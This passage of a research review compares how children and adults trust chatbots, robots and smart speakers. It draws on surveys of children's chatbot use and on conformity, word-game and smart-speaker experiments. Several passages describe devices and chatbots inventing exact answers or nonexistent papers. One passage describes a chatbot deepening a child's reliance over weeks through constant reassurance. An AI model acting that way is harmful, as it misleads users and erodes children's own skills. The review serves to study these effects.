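
Children who can type also confide in a different way, through chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults in Britain turn to chatbots for companionship. According to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the Irish online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September 2026. Among the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of the child users used one daily, and that 64% of adults had used a chatbot in the same period.

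Other British figures for the same behaviour range from 9% to 35%, mostly because the questions differ. *Me, Myself, & AI* (2025), by the British online-safety organisation Internet Matters, drew on a survey of 1,000 children, 64% of whom used chatbots.

| Survey | Who the figure covers | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, earlier in 2026 | Children aged 8 to 17 | Had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% |
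| Ofcom, August and September 2026 | Chatbot users aged 8 to 17 | Used a chatbot for company or someone to talk to | 9% |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | Children who use chatbots | Talking to one is like talking to a friend | 35% |
| Internet Matters, 2025 | Children who use chatbots | Had no one else to speak to | 12% |

Ofcom's later figure of 9% covers only chatbot users, who make up 81% of children online, so it equals about 7% of children online. That is lower than the 11% from earlier in the year, but the earlier question was about AI in general and included the words "as a friend", so the two surveys don't show that children are confiding less.

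The 35% of children who said that talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend don't necessarily use it for company, since a child can say this just because the chatbot chats in a friendly way. Among children whom Internet Matters counts as vulnerable, the figure was 50%. The 12% with no one else to speak to may matter most, since they aren't choosing the chatbot over a person.

These survey questions probably miss many confiding conversations. A girl who asks a chatbot to help her word an apology to a friend, and ends up describing the whole quarrel, might tick "advice", or even "schoolwork" if the exchange began with an essay. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that British teenagers overwhelmingly treat ChatGPT as a confidant rather than a romantic partner, and that the government's planned ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s therefore targets the wrong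 danger.

Teenagers who confide in AI often think it grasps what they mean. *Do AI Companions Understand?* (McStay and Bakir, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18, most of whom said that the companions understand. They may have meant that a companion follows their sentences or that it shares their feelings. The survey may also have missed teenagers who stopped using AI companions, or never started, because they think AI doesn't understand them. But if many respondents meant that companions share their feelings, then the belief that machines have little inner life, which children usually acquire by about 11, doesn't always stop teenagers from thinking this about a machine that can answer a confession fluently.

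According to Children of the Digital Age, Ofcom's discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), is concerned less with any one harmful message than with how a conversation develops over weeks, as a chatbot adapts to what a child has told it and keeps offering reassurance. For example, a child might ask it to settle every disagreement with her friends. Each reply could be harmless and pass a filter that checks replies one at a time, while the child got less and less practice at settling disagreements herself. Researchers have not yet established how often this happens or what effects it has.

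### When fondness leads to compliance

Children's affection for a device matters more if it can change what they think or do. In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Randi Williams and colleagues (2018) tested a talking doll's influence on children aged 4 to 10. When the doll said whether it thought misbehaviour was acceptable, children often shifted their judgments towards the doll's view. The doll was much less successful at persuading them to disobey an instruction.

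A child can change her opinion about someone else's behaviour without getting into trouble, but disobeying may get her into trouble with an adult who is probably nearby. So a device seems to have most influence where the child has no firm view and nobody else has told her what to do. The Winnipeg experiment on tidying up fits this. The children had no reason to prefer the red paper to the white, and they followed a robot's instructions even after it had got names wrong.

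Children who are fond of a doll may comply with it for other reasons. It may sound sure of itself, or disagreeing may feel rude, and robots in a group can sway children by sheer numbers. To isolate the effect of fondness, researchers would have to deliver the same bad advice through a doll the child has owned for months and through one she has just met. The preschoolers who came to talk like their storytelling robot picked up vocabulary, which suggests that influence can grow with acquaintance but doesn't show that they would follow the robot's advice. Van Straten and colleagues, who counted compliance as a sign of trust, found no consistent link between how absorbed children were in a robot and how much they trusted it.

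If fondness does add to a device's influence, the risk is greatest on moral and social questions, because children have trouble checking the answers and the doll influenced them on these topics. A child who is fond of a device is also more likely to ask it such questions, since people don't usually ask someone they dislike for advice about a quarrel.

### Company in place of what?

Evidence that these devices can benefit children does not come only from their makers' advertising. In the reviewed experiments, children who played with a robot were happier than children who played alone. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge project thought AI toys could help children's communication skills, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." According to Internet Matters, one advantage of chatbots is that children can ask them questions without being judged, which matters, for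 example, to a 12-year-old who is too embarrassed to ask anybody about her body.

Goodacre mainly fears that young children will take their feelings and needs to a toy "instead of sharing them with a grown-up". If the toy then misreads the feeling, the child gets comfort from neither the toy nor an adult. A toy that read feelings well would solve that problem, but the child might then have less reason to look for a parent. Adults who weren't in the room would also learn less about what was troubling her. The Cambridge researchers therefore advise families to keep AI toys in shared spaces and play with them together.

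Both cases depend on what the device replaces. Children feel closer to robots than to things but less close than they do to people, so a robot is probably better for a child than being alone and worse than being with a friend. A child may lose nothing by spending an hour with Gabbo while a parent cooks dinner, but she could lose something if she would otherwise have spent that hour playing with her brother. Surveys that measure only whether children use chatbots for company can't distinguish these situations. Researchers would have to record how children spent that time, and whom they talked to, before they had the device.

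Unlike a stuffed bear, a toy that runs on a chatbot generally sends what a child tells it to a company's computers, and the child is unlikely to think about that. Many parents in the Cambridge project worried about what the toy recorded and where the recordings went. While choosing a toy to study, the researchers found that many products' privacy practices were unclear or lacked important details. Children under about 11 judged location tracking almost entirely by its usefulness, so they may not share their parents' worry.

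## Children and adults tested on the same tasks

Children sometimes change their minds when a doll disagrees with them, and adults sometimes accept what machines tell them too. A few research teams have given children and adults the same tasks, from judging the length of a line to choosing between two smart speakers. Children rely on the machine more than adults do on some tasks and less on others.

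### Three robots and an obvious answer

In a 1951 experiment, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked male students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was secretly working for Asch. In two-thirds of the rounds, these helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke, and the students went along with them in 32% of those rounds. Psychologists use the term conformity for giving a group's answer even when it contradicts what one sees.

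In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) replaced the human helpers in Asch's conformity experiment with three Nao robots. Each robot had its own voice and eye colour, fidgeted a little while waiting, and sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The robots answered before the participant in all 18 rounds and gave a wrong answer in 12.

Sixty adults took the test in a university laboratory: 20 alone, 20 beside three people who gave scripted answers, and 20 beside the robots. Forty-three children aged 7 to 9 took it in a primary school in Plymouth, England: 21 alone and 22 beside the robots.

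When the people beside them were wrong, adults had about 80% lower odds of a right answer than adults who were alone. Adults beside the robots did as well as adults who were alone. Children beside the robots did worse than children who were alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In the other rounds they did slightly better, if anything, so the robots weren't just distracting them. When the robots were wrong, 74% of the children's mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with about half if the children had picked at random between the two wrong lines.

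The contrast between children and adults in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds. Vollmer and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so they never tested whether the robots swayed children more than adults. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without the groups really differing. Only 20 adults were tested beside the robots, so the margin of error is wide. It runs from odds of a right answer about 37% lower than for adults alone to odds 2.7 times as high, so the adults may have conformed somewhat.

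The experiment also didn't test children with a human group. That would have meant training other children to pass as fellow participants, which is hard to do convincingly. The results therefore can't show whether 8-year-olds yield to robots more than they would to three classmates. They may yield to any group more than adults do.

Children may also repeat the group's answer without believing it, because they don't want to stand out. In Asch's research, people who could write their answers privately tended to resist the group, but the Plymouth children had to answer aloud. They may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that most robots will belong to a person or organisation, so pressure from a robot may often be indirect pressure from people.

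In the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions*, Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, suggests that children may feel more affinity with robots than adults do. He asks what would happen if robots suggested which products to buy. The experiment didn't test this, but a child should be easier to sway about a product than about which line is longer.

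The finding that adults don't conform to robots seems to hold only when all the others in the group are robots. In 2014, an earlier team led by Jürgen Brandstetter had also found that adults followed a group of people but not a group of four Naos. But in *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) put a single robot in a group of people, and adults did conform. They conformed less when the robot disagreed with the rest of the group. If the robot gave the right answer, adults also got more answers right, though a person who did the same had a stronger effect. If it gave a different wrong answer, adults were no more accurate.

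The case where the robot disagrees with the rest of the group is better evidence that adults take robots seriously, because the robot alone causes the change in their answers. A talking device in a family is also more likely to be one voice among several people than one of three robots. Qin and colleagues tested no children, so nobody knows whether the difference between children and adults would hold in a group of people and robots.

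### A partner that starts getting words wrong

Adults can tell which line is longer and know far more facts than children, but a game with made-up words removes that advantage. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports on 168 American children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults who played the same online game. In each of eight rounds, the player saw an odd object and three possible names for it. A partner on video, either a woman called Anne or a Nao robot, suggested one of the names. The player then chose a name and immediately learned who was correct.

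The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each wrong answer, it reacted in one of three ways. A "mistaken" partner shook its head and said it had made a mistake. An "apologetic" partner did the same and added, "I am so sorry." An "uncooperative" partner pointed and said, "ha ha I told you the wrong one." With two partners and three reactions, the game had six versions, and 28 children and 28 adults played each one.

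In the first round, when players knew nothing about their partner, about 61% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the name their partner gave, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Both age groups agreed with the robot and the woman almost equally often. Adults' agreement rose after their partner gave one right answer, and children's rose after two.

The next table shows what happened once the partner began to fail. The percentages from round 6 onward are the lowest and highest among the six versions.

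| Round | Partner's record before the round | Children who chose its name | Adults who chose its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 61% | 81% |
| 6 | 4 right, 1 wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | 4 right, 2 wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | 4 right, 3 wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Whether the adults trusted the partner too much depends on how they judged its record. Someone who only counted right answers should still have followed the partner in round 8, because it had been right 4 times out of 7 (57%) and a guess succeeds 33% of the time. Someone who noticed that all the right answers came before all the wrong ones should have stopped by about round 7. People who noticed the change could do better in the game, because the partner was never right again and either of the other two names counted as correct. By round 8, even the adults chose the partner's name about as often as they would have at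 random.

By round 7, the uncooperative woman had gloated twice that she had given a wrong name on purpose. In that round, 15 of the 28 adults still chose her name, compared with 2 of the 28 children, and counting can't explain the adults' choice. When questioned after the game, adults said that the uncooperative partner meant harm, but they hadn't acted on this while playing.

Flanagan and colleagues measured how much the share of rounds in which a player agreed with the partner changed from rounds 1 to 5 to rounds 6 to 8. It fell by 0.33 for adults, or about one round in three, and by 0.45 for children aged 6 and 7. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.31 standard deviations. It is slightly stronger evidence of an age difference than its size suggests, because adults started from a higher level and so had more trust to lose.

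The paper describes the effect of age as U-shaped, with preschoolers and adults trusting a failing partner more than 6- and 7-year-olds do. The difference between 6- and 7-year-olds and adults has better support than the whole curve. In the analysis of children alone, older children did agree with the partner less than younger ones, both before and after the errors began. But in the only analysis with all three groups, the loss of trust among 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ significantly from the loss among older children or adults.

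The two age groups also played under different conditions. Each child played on a Zoom call, with a parent or guardian beside them and an experimenter reading out the instructions and results. The adults signed up through the research recruitment site Prolific and played unsupervised. Copying the partner takes no thought, so a bored adult who did it would look like a trusting one. Flanagan and colleagues added questions to check attention and stopped the videos if an adult switched to another window. These measures reduce the problem, but an adult can pass an attention check and still not care about the answers.

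#### When the robot says sorry

An apology helped the robot only with 6- and 7-year-olds. The odds that they would agree with a robot that had apologised were 3.3 times the odds that they would agree with a woman who had apologised in the same words. When the robot admitted a mistake without apologising, these children trusted it less than 4- and 5-year-olds did. Adults' trust did not depend reliably on how the partner reacted to a mistake, or on whether the partner was a robot.

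Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children take a person's apology as good manners but a robot's as sincere, since nobody expects a machine to know that it ought to apologise. The evidence for the effect is weak because the confidence interval is wide (1.1 to 10.2), the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and each combination of partner, reaction and age had only about 14 children.

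If the effect is real, children who forgave the apologetic robot lost rounds that less forgiving children won, because the robot got every remaining answer wrong. An apology doesn't help predict whether the next answer will be right unless something about the robot has changed.

#### Slow to give up on people too

Children and adults also trusted the robot for different reasons. Children who thought it knew the answers to a lot of questions trusted it more, but whether they believed it could think had no detectable effect, unlike in Brink and Wellman's experiment with 3-year-olds. Adults who saw the robot as more humanlike, or as better able to think, trusted it less. Adults may want a machine to behave like a search engine, and may take any sign of personality to mean that it will be less reliable.

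But adults were just as slow to give up on the woman when she failed, so their slowness has little to do with robots. Flanagan and colleagues cite Ronfard and Lane (2019), *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, who found that adults lost trust in an inaccurate person more slowly than children aged 4 to 7 did. Ronfard and Lane speculate that adults have learned from experience that people are rarely right or wrong every time.

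*(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* shows that children can also be slow to lose trust after an error. Children and adults chose between a teacher and the internet as a source. Most had no preference at first, and the choices did not differ by age. Then either the teacher or the internet got something familiar wrong, and most of the children and most of the adults went on trusting it as before. Each person made only two choices before the error and two after it, however, so the study could miss a modest loss of trust.

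### Asking a device and believing it

Each player in Flanagan's experiment had one partner and could either rely on it or guess. In other experiments, people chose between a device and a person, and adults favored the device more than young children did.

The oldest of these studies is *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, in which Nicholaus Noles, Judith Danovitch and Patrick Shafto (2015) tested 20 four-year-olds, 20 five-year-olds and 21 university students. A laptop showed two windows. The experimenter said that one was a program that searched the internet for answers and the other was a live video chat with a man in another city. She typed each question into both windows. Both answered after five seconds, the program by displaying a picture and the man by holding one up.

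Both sources first answered four easy questions, such as which animal says moo, and each got one wrong. Because the sources had equal records, participants could choose between them only based on what they thought of programs and people.

In three rounds, the experimenter asked the participant where to take a question about an unfamiliar animal, such as where pangolins sleep. In three other rounds, the program and the man gave conflicting answers about an invented animal, and the participant said who was right. The table shows the share of choices that went to the program.

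| | Age 4 | Age 5 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the program | 28% | 45% | 95% |
| Believed the program | 40% | 68% | 67% |

Five-year-olds believed the program as often as students did but were much less keen to ask it. The students nearly always asked the program, yet when it contradicted the man, they believed it only two-thirds of the time. Their eagerness to ask it may reflect habit more than trust, since few adults would video-call a stranger to look up a fact about an animal. Whether a study found a large gap between 5-year-olds and adults or none would therefore depend on whether it recorded whom people asked or whom they believed.

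Li and colleagues gave 30 adults the same task as the Chinese preschoolers who chose between a Xiaomi speaker and a woman. In the first experiment, where neither had a track record, adults were more willing than children of any age to ask the speaker, and more likely to say they trusted it and to adopt its answer. The difference between adults and 4-year-olds was about one standard deviation on each measure. The difference between adults and 6-year-olds was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations, because the preference for the speaker had already begun to grow by age 6.

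Some questions were about the names of objects, and others were about the customs of an invented people, such as what to wear to their festival. Both adults and children were slightly more willing to ask the speaker about objects than about customs, by 0.14 standard deviations. The type of question made no reliable difference to whose answer they believed. Questions about real customs might have produced a stronger preference, since neither people nor machines could have any experience of an invented festival.

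In the second experiment, with 30 new adults, one of the informants had a record of wrong answers. When the speaker was the unreliable one, adults turned away from it and were more likely than children of any age to ask the woman instead. The age groups did not reliably differ in whose answer they finally accepted.

These adults quickly stopped relying on a failing device, whereas the adults in the word game were slow to stop relying on a failing partner, probably because the set-ups differed. In Li and colleagues' study, the experimenter said at the start which informant would give wrong answers, and a reliable alternative was available. In Flanagan and colleagues' game, the partner became unreliable without warning. Adults seem to make good use of a warning, but a few errors in a row may not be enough for them to conclude that a source has become unreliable.

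### Speakers that admit they don't know

A device can also go wrong by answering a question that has no knowable answer. In 2016, Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues introduced the term "virtuous ignorance" for admitting ignorance in such a case. *Is it OK if Alexa doesn't know?*, by Girouard-Hallam, Williams-Gant and colleagues, tested whether children and adults value it in a smart speaker. The study presented 12 pairs of speakers to 124 American children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents. In each pair, one speaker gave an exact answer to a question, and the other said it didn't know because nobody could answer precisely. Participants said which speaker was better.

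Eight of the twelve questions were unanswerable. Four asked for counts that no one could make, such as the number of leaves on all the trees in the world, which one speaker put at exactly 809,343,573,353,235. Four others asked about the future, such as the most popular boys' name three years from now, which a speaker said would definitely be Blaise. The remaining four questions had answers, like the number of keys on a piano.

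When a question had an answer, children of all ages preferred the speaker that gave it, and less than a quarter of the time they chose the one that said it didn't know. When a question was unanswerable, the youngest children usually preferred the speaker that made up an answer. From about age 8, most children chose the honest speaker for questions about the future, but they didn't do so consistently for questions about impossible counts until about age 10. Parents preferred the honest speaker more than children did and treated the two kinds of unanswerable question alike.

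This comparison best supports the idea that adults know better. A chatbot can invent a precise figure for almost anything, and a 6-year-old would probably think it the better device for doing so. But the children were judging which speaker was better, and may not have believed its number. To a young child, a good speaker may be one that does its job by answering. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues also note that reasoning about large numbers may be harder for children under 10 than reasoning about the future. A child needs some idea of how many trees there are to recognize that an exact count of leaves is absurd.

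#### The same mistake about human experts

Children make a similar mistake about people. When Kominsky and colleagues used the same kind of question with pairs of human experts, children began to favour the honest one at around 9. But these children came to accept "I don't know" for different questions in a different order, earlier for counts and later for predictions than the children who judged speakers. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect a device to be no better than a person at predicting the future, but extremely good at counting. If so, children were applying a sensible belief about computers to a case where it doesn't hold.

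Confidence has a similar effect. In an experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2011), which Girouard-Hallam and colleagues summarise, 5- and 6-year-olds and adults all began by trusting a confident person over a cautious one. When they learned that the confident person had been wrong before, the adults switched to the cautious person but the children did not. These adults, unlike those in the word game, changed their minds quickly, perhaps because the error showed that the confidence was unfounded.

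Girouard-Hallam and colleagues report that children who used smart speakers were more willing to accept the invented answers, particularly at older ages. They suggest that these children may have used a speaker as a calculator and come to think it could work out anything. However, the published figures can't all be right. The estimate for counting questions is 1.17, which lies outside its confidence interval of −1.04 to −0.08, and the estimate for questions about the future also lies outside its interval. Until the team corrects the figures, it is safer to rely on the 2022 experiments, in which having a voice assistant at home made no difference to children's preference for one.

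### Warnings about links

Children can also be more cautious than adults. *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses* (Kang and Rau, 2025) compared 100 children aged 6 to 11, 100 adults aged 22 to 59 and 100 adults aged 66 to 79. A hidden person controlled the voice assistant, which replied in seven forms that combined pictures, text and hyperlinks.

The younger adults generally trusted all seven forms. The oldest adults trusted pictures and text but were wary of links because they worried about online scams. Children also had little trust in links, largely because their parents had warned them, and they trusted replies that combined text with a link even less.

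The children were cautious because someone had taught them a rule. The rule is good for deciding where to click but poor for judging whether an answer is true, since a link can also lead to an encyclopedia. Their caution shows that children can learn to distrust part of what a device offers without having been harmed by it themselves.

*What Do Children and Parents Want and Perceive in Conversational Agents?* (2022) describes workshops in which children and parents from several countries learned to build programs for Alexa and discussed its effects on society. When the children talked about trusting Alexa, they most often mentioned how competent and predictable it was. They may have focused on these qualities because they had just learned how such programs work.

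### Following a robot through smoke

Striking evidence that adults overtrust machines comes from an experiment that included no children. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" lead volunteers one at a time to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While each volunteer sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had come in by.

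Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that all 26 volunteers in the main experiment followed a robot during an emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The paper gives a total of 42 volunteers, most of them students, which suggests that the other 16 took part in follow-up sessions. In some sessions, the experimenter told the volunteer that the robot had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

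Some of this behaviour was reasonable. The robot's trouble finding a conference room is weak evidence about whether it knows the way out, and there was an exit where it pointed. Volunteers in a university study might also have guessed that the smoke was part of it and felt safe. Walking toward a dark, blocked room is much harder to defend.

The researchers think that under time pressure the robot became an authority figure. They note that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes earlier. Describing his team's work in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Robinette's co-author Alan Wagner (2024) still argued that people tend to overtrust robots in an evacuation. Nobody has tested whether a child would also have followed the robot, and researchers are unlikely to run an experiment that frightens children with smoke. The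 experiment shows how much adults can overtrust a robot, but not whether they do so more than children.

### Who relied on the device more

The tasks with both age groups compare like this:

| Task | Ages of the children | Who relied on the device more | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging lines beside three robots | 7 to 9 | Children | No test of the difference between the ages |
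| First guess in the word game | 4 to 7 | Adults | Adults played unsupervised |
| Word game after the partner turned wrong | 6 to 7 | Adults | Small difference, unsupervised adults |
| Choosing a program or a person to ask | 4 to 5 | Adults | Small groups, and asking may only be habit |
| Choosing a new speaker or a woman | 4 to 6 | Adults | Adults were mostly in their early twenties |
| Choosing whom to ask after the speaker had been wrong | 3 to 5 | Children | The experimenter said who would be wrong |
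| An invented answer or "I don't know" | 5 to 12 | Children, especially those under 8 | "Better" may not mean "believed" |
| Replies with links | 6 to 11 | Adults under 60 | Children were following parents' warnings |

Adults trust a new device more than children do at first. This is the best-supported result, found in three separate experiments. Search programs and smart speakers are usually right about facts, so an adult who expects that may judge them more accurately than a 4-year-old who would rather ask a man on a video call.

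Neither age group was consistently better at judging a device that was wrong or claimed to know what it couldn't. Young children were worse than adults at seeing that an exact answer was impossible, and children went along with robots that were plainly wrong, though perhaps only out loud. Adults were worse than children at learning to stop trusting a partner that was no longer right. So a parent has good reason to worry about a 6-year-old who asks a chatbot how many fish are in the sea, but if the question is what an unusual kitchen tool is called, the parent is probably more likely than the child to accept the device's answer.

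The adults' average age also varied between these experiments. It was about 22 for those who chose between the speaker and the woman, 23 for those who used the search program, 34 for those in the word game and 41 for the parents who judged honest speakers. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations of American adults, 1,530 people in total, who saw replies from a simulated chatbot. Those aged 18 to 26 consistently differed from the older generations. The adults' strong preference for devices in the search and speaker experiments may therefore be partly a preference of students, and the children's parents might have chosen differently.

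## Developmental reasons why children may miss a device's errors

Children have to notice a device's mistakes before they can lose trust in it because of them. Most experiments made the mistakes easy to notice. In the word game where 6- and 7-year-olds lost trust sooner than adults, players learned the right answer after every round, and in the naming tasks the informants misnamed familiar objects such as balls and shoes. At home, no one corrects a smart speaker's answers for the child.

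Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a child might accept a wrong answer. Most come from studies of how children treat people, and some apply to machines better than others.

### A habit of believing what people say

Most of what adults tell small children is true, so it makes sense for children to believe it without much thought. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal and three of his students tested how strong this habit is in 3-year-olds (University of Virginia, 2010). An adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups. She told some children that it was under the other cup. For the rest, she silently put an arrow on the wrong cup. The child then looked under one cup and kept the sticker if it was there.

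After a few of the eight rounds, the children who saw the arrow learned to look under the other cup. Of the 16 children who heard the false claim, nine looked where the adult told them in every round and never found a sticker. A child who picked cups at random would have about a 1 in 256 chance of missing all eight stickers.

In a second experiment in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, children who could both see and hear the deceiving adult were misled more than those who could only hear her. A smart speaker has no face, so the bias to trust testimony may be weaker with a speaker than with a person in the room. In other experiments, 3-year-olds kept following a wolf puppet's misleading advice about which box held a sticker, but they did better when they thought they were responding to a mechanical cue. Both results fit the finding in Singapore that younger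 children doubted an inaccurate robot more than an inaccurate adult. A robot that talks, gestures and looks at the child might restore some of the bias.

Children's habit of believing what they are told also fades early. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard her say it was somewhere else. Most 3-year-olds looked where she said it was, while 4- and 5-year-olds looked where they had seen her put it. The habit may therefore help explain why a 3-year-old believes a talking doll, but it doesn't explain well why a 10-year-old copies a chatbot's mistake into her homework.

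Children may also agree with a claim they don't believe. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found it was false. Of these children, 29% or 43% still endorsed it, depending on which kind of experimenter they had met. Experiments that record only what children say may therefore make them look more credulous than they are. Jaswal's experiment avoids much of this problem, because a child who went along with the adult out of politeness lost a sticker each time.

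### Knowing too little to catch a mistake

A child can reject a wrong answer only if it conflicts with something she knows. Even young children can do this well when they have the relevant knowledge. In the first experiment of Orticio, Meyer and Kidd's *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, 4- to 7-year-olds who heard a mixture of true and false statements about animals judged 8.4 out of ten correctly on average.

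Children can ask a chatbot about subjects they know nothing about, where they are less likely to notice its errors. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, review research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or *Star Wars* readily noticed ChatGPT's errors on those subjects, while children trusted it too much on subjects they didn't know. When children don't know a subject, they judge an answer by how it looks. Some middle-school students accepted a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because ChatGPT had set out its steps neatly. Others trusted a list of nonexistent scientific papers because the titles and dates looked plausible.

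Dangol and colleagues also gave 21 children aged 6 to 11 a task in which errors were easy to see. The children solved puzzles by working out how one pattern of coloured squares turned into another, then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to solve the same puzzles and compared its pattern with theirs. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly spotted the differences, because they already had the answer in front of them. Newer models make such mistakes much less often.

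Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every missed error, however. Dangol and colleagues cite a class of eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14, who were researching prophets for an assignment. An AI-assisted search returned the statement that "the Christian prophet Moses got chocolate stains out of T-shirts", and students wrote it down, though they could have doubted it without knowing much about Moses.

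Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic vigilance online*, found something similar in a controlled test of 48 children aged 8 to 10. Each child saw pairs of webpages on the same topic, and one page in each pair contained three obvious flaws. Depending on the child's group, the flaws were spelling mistakes, exaggerations or false facts, such as a claim that seals are bright green. The two pages then disagreed about something new to the child. Only the children who had seen spelling mistakes reliably sided with the page without flaws. An 8-year-old presumably knows that seals aren't green, but she has to compare the sentence with what she knows, whereas a misspelled word looks wrong at once. The groups were small, so a modest effect of the false facts could have gone undetected.

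### A device that is wrong one time in five

Missing errors can make a device seem more accurate than it is. In an invented example, a device answers 20 questions and gets 4 wrong, so it is 80% accurate. A child notices a quarter of the errors, an adult notices four-fifths, and both assume the other answers were right. On average, the child would notice 1 error and judge the device 95% accurate, while the adult would notice 3.2 and judge it 84% accurate.

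The accuracy a person perceives is 1 − (error rate × share of errors noticed). For the child, that is 1 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 0.95. The table also includes figures for the same child on her favourite subject, where she notices nine errors in ten. The last column is based on the assumption that she is equally likely to notice each error and that noticing one doesn't help her notice the next.

| Who is judging | Errors noticed, out of 4 | Accuracy perceived | Chance of noticing no errors |
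|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 95% | 32% |
| Adult | 3.2 | 84% | 0.2% |
| Child on her favourite subject | 3.6 | 82% | 0.01% |

Almost a third of children like the first one would notice no errors and could reasonably conclude that the device was always right. None of these children is gullible, since they all judge the device by the part of its record that they see.

The example could explain why children do well in experiments but trust devices too much at home. If an experimenter makes all the errors obvious, children are no longer at a disadvantage in noticing them, and the results depend on how quickly each person stops trusting a bad informant. In the word game, children did so more quickly than adults.

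Real children also mistake right answers for errors. If the child does this with one of the 16 right answers, her estimate drops to 90%, which is closer to the truth, but only because she made another mistake. The adult's figure is generous too. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which learners often missed a chatbot's errors because they trusted it too much, had too much to take in or wanted to finish quickly. An adult asking about an unfamiliar subject may notice no more errors than a child would.

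Better devices would narrow the gap. If the device made one error in 20 answers instead of four, and the child and adult still noticed the same share of errors, the child would overestimate its accuracy by less than 4 percentage points and the adult by 1. But the mistakes that remain in a good chatbot may be the hardest to notice.

### Sounding sure

People who can't check an answer often go by how sure the speaker sounds. This is sensible, since people tend to hesitate when they don't know, but some people always sound sure. So a listener also needs to know how well a speaker's confidence matches her accuracy, which psychologists call calibration.

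In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2011) tested whether children consider how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014), children aged 5 and 6 and adults heard a story about an accident with two witnesses, each right about one detail and wrong about another. One witness was confident both times, while the other was confident when she was right and unsure when she was wrong. Both then gave further facts confidently, and the participants said whom they believed.

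Two witnesses each made one correct and one incorrect statement. The first sounded confident about both, and the second only about the correct one. Adults believed the second witness because she had known when she was unsure, but children believed the one who had always sounded confident.

Adults lost this advantage when they had to do a second task at the same time, and they then favoured the confident witness, as the children had. Tenney and colleagues suggest that children may find it too demanding to track both confidence and accuracy. An adult who half-listens to a smart speaker while cooking may have much the same difficulty as a 6-year-old.

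Children can notice a confident speaker's mistakes. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues showed 96 children aged 4 and 5 videos of two women talking about animals. Half of the children first heard one woman describe four familiar animals hesitantly but correctly, while the other was confident but wrong about all four, saying, for example, that whales live in the ground. The women then disagreed about unfamiliar animals, such as the lanternfish.

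Children sided with the confident woman 59% of the time when they had heard nothing about the familiar animals, and 41% of the time when they had heard her get them all wrong. Both figures differ only narrowly from chance, but the change with age is clearer. Children up to about 5 years and 1 month split evenly between the women, while older children chose the confident woman 32% of the time.

Five-year-olds can thus give a bad record more weight than a confident manner. Tenney's 5- and 6-year-olds failed at a harder task, in which they had to notice when each witness had been confident. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in five studies with 3-year-olds, 4-year-olds and adults. An informant said, either with certainty or as a guess, that one of two blocks would make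 a machine play music. The participants then saw that the other block worked better.

Gelpí and colleagues compared people's later choices with a mathematical model of a listener. In the model, an informant who knows about a block is nearly always right about it, and one who doesn't is right half the time. The full version also includes self-knowledge, or how well informants can tell whether they know. Self-knowledge can affect how reliable an informant's confident answers are. For example, two friends might each know the answers to six out of ten yes-or-no questions and guess the other four, getting two right. Both get eight right, but if only one admits when she is guessing, all of her confident answers are correct, compared with 80% for the friend who always sounds sure.

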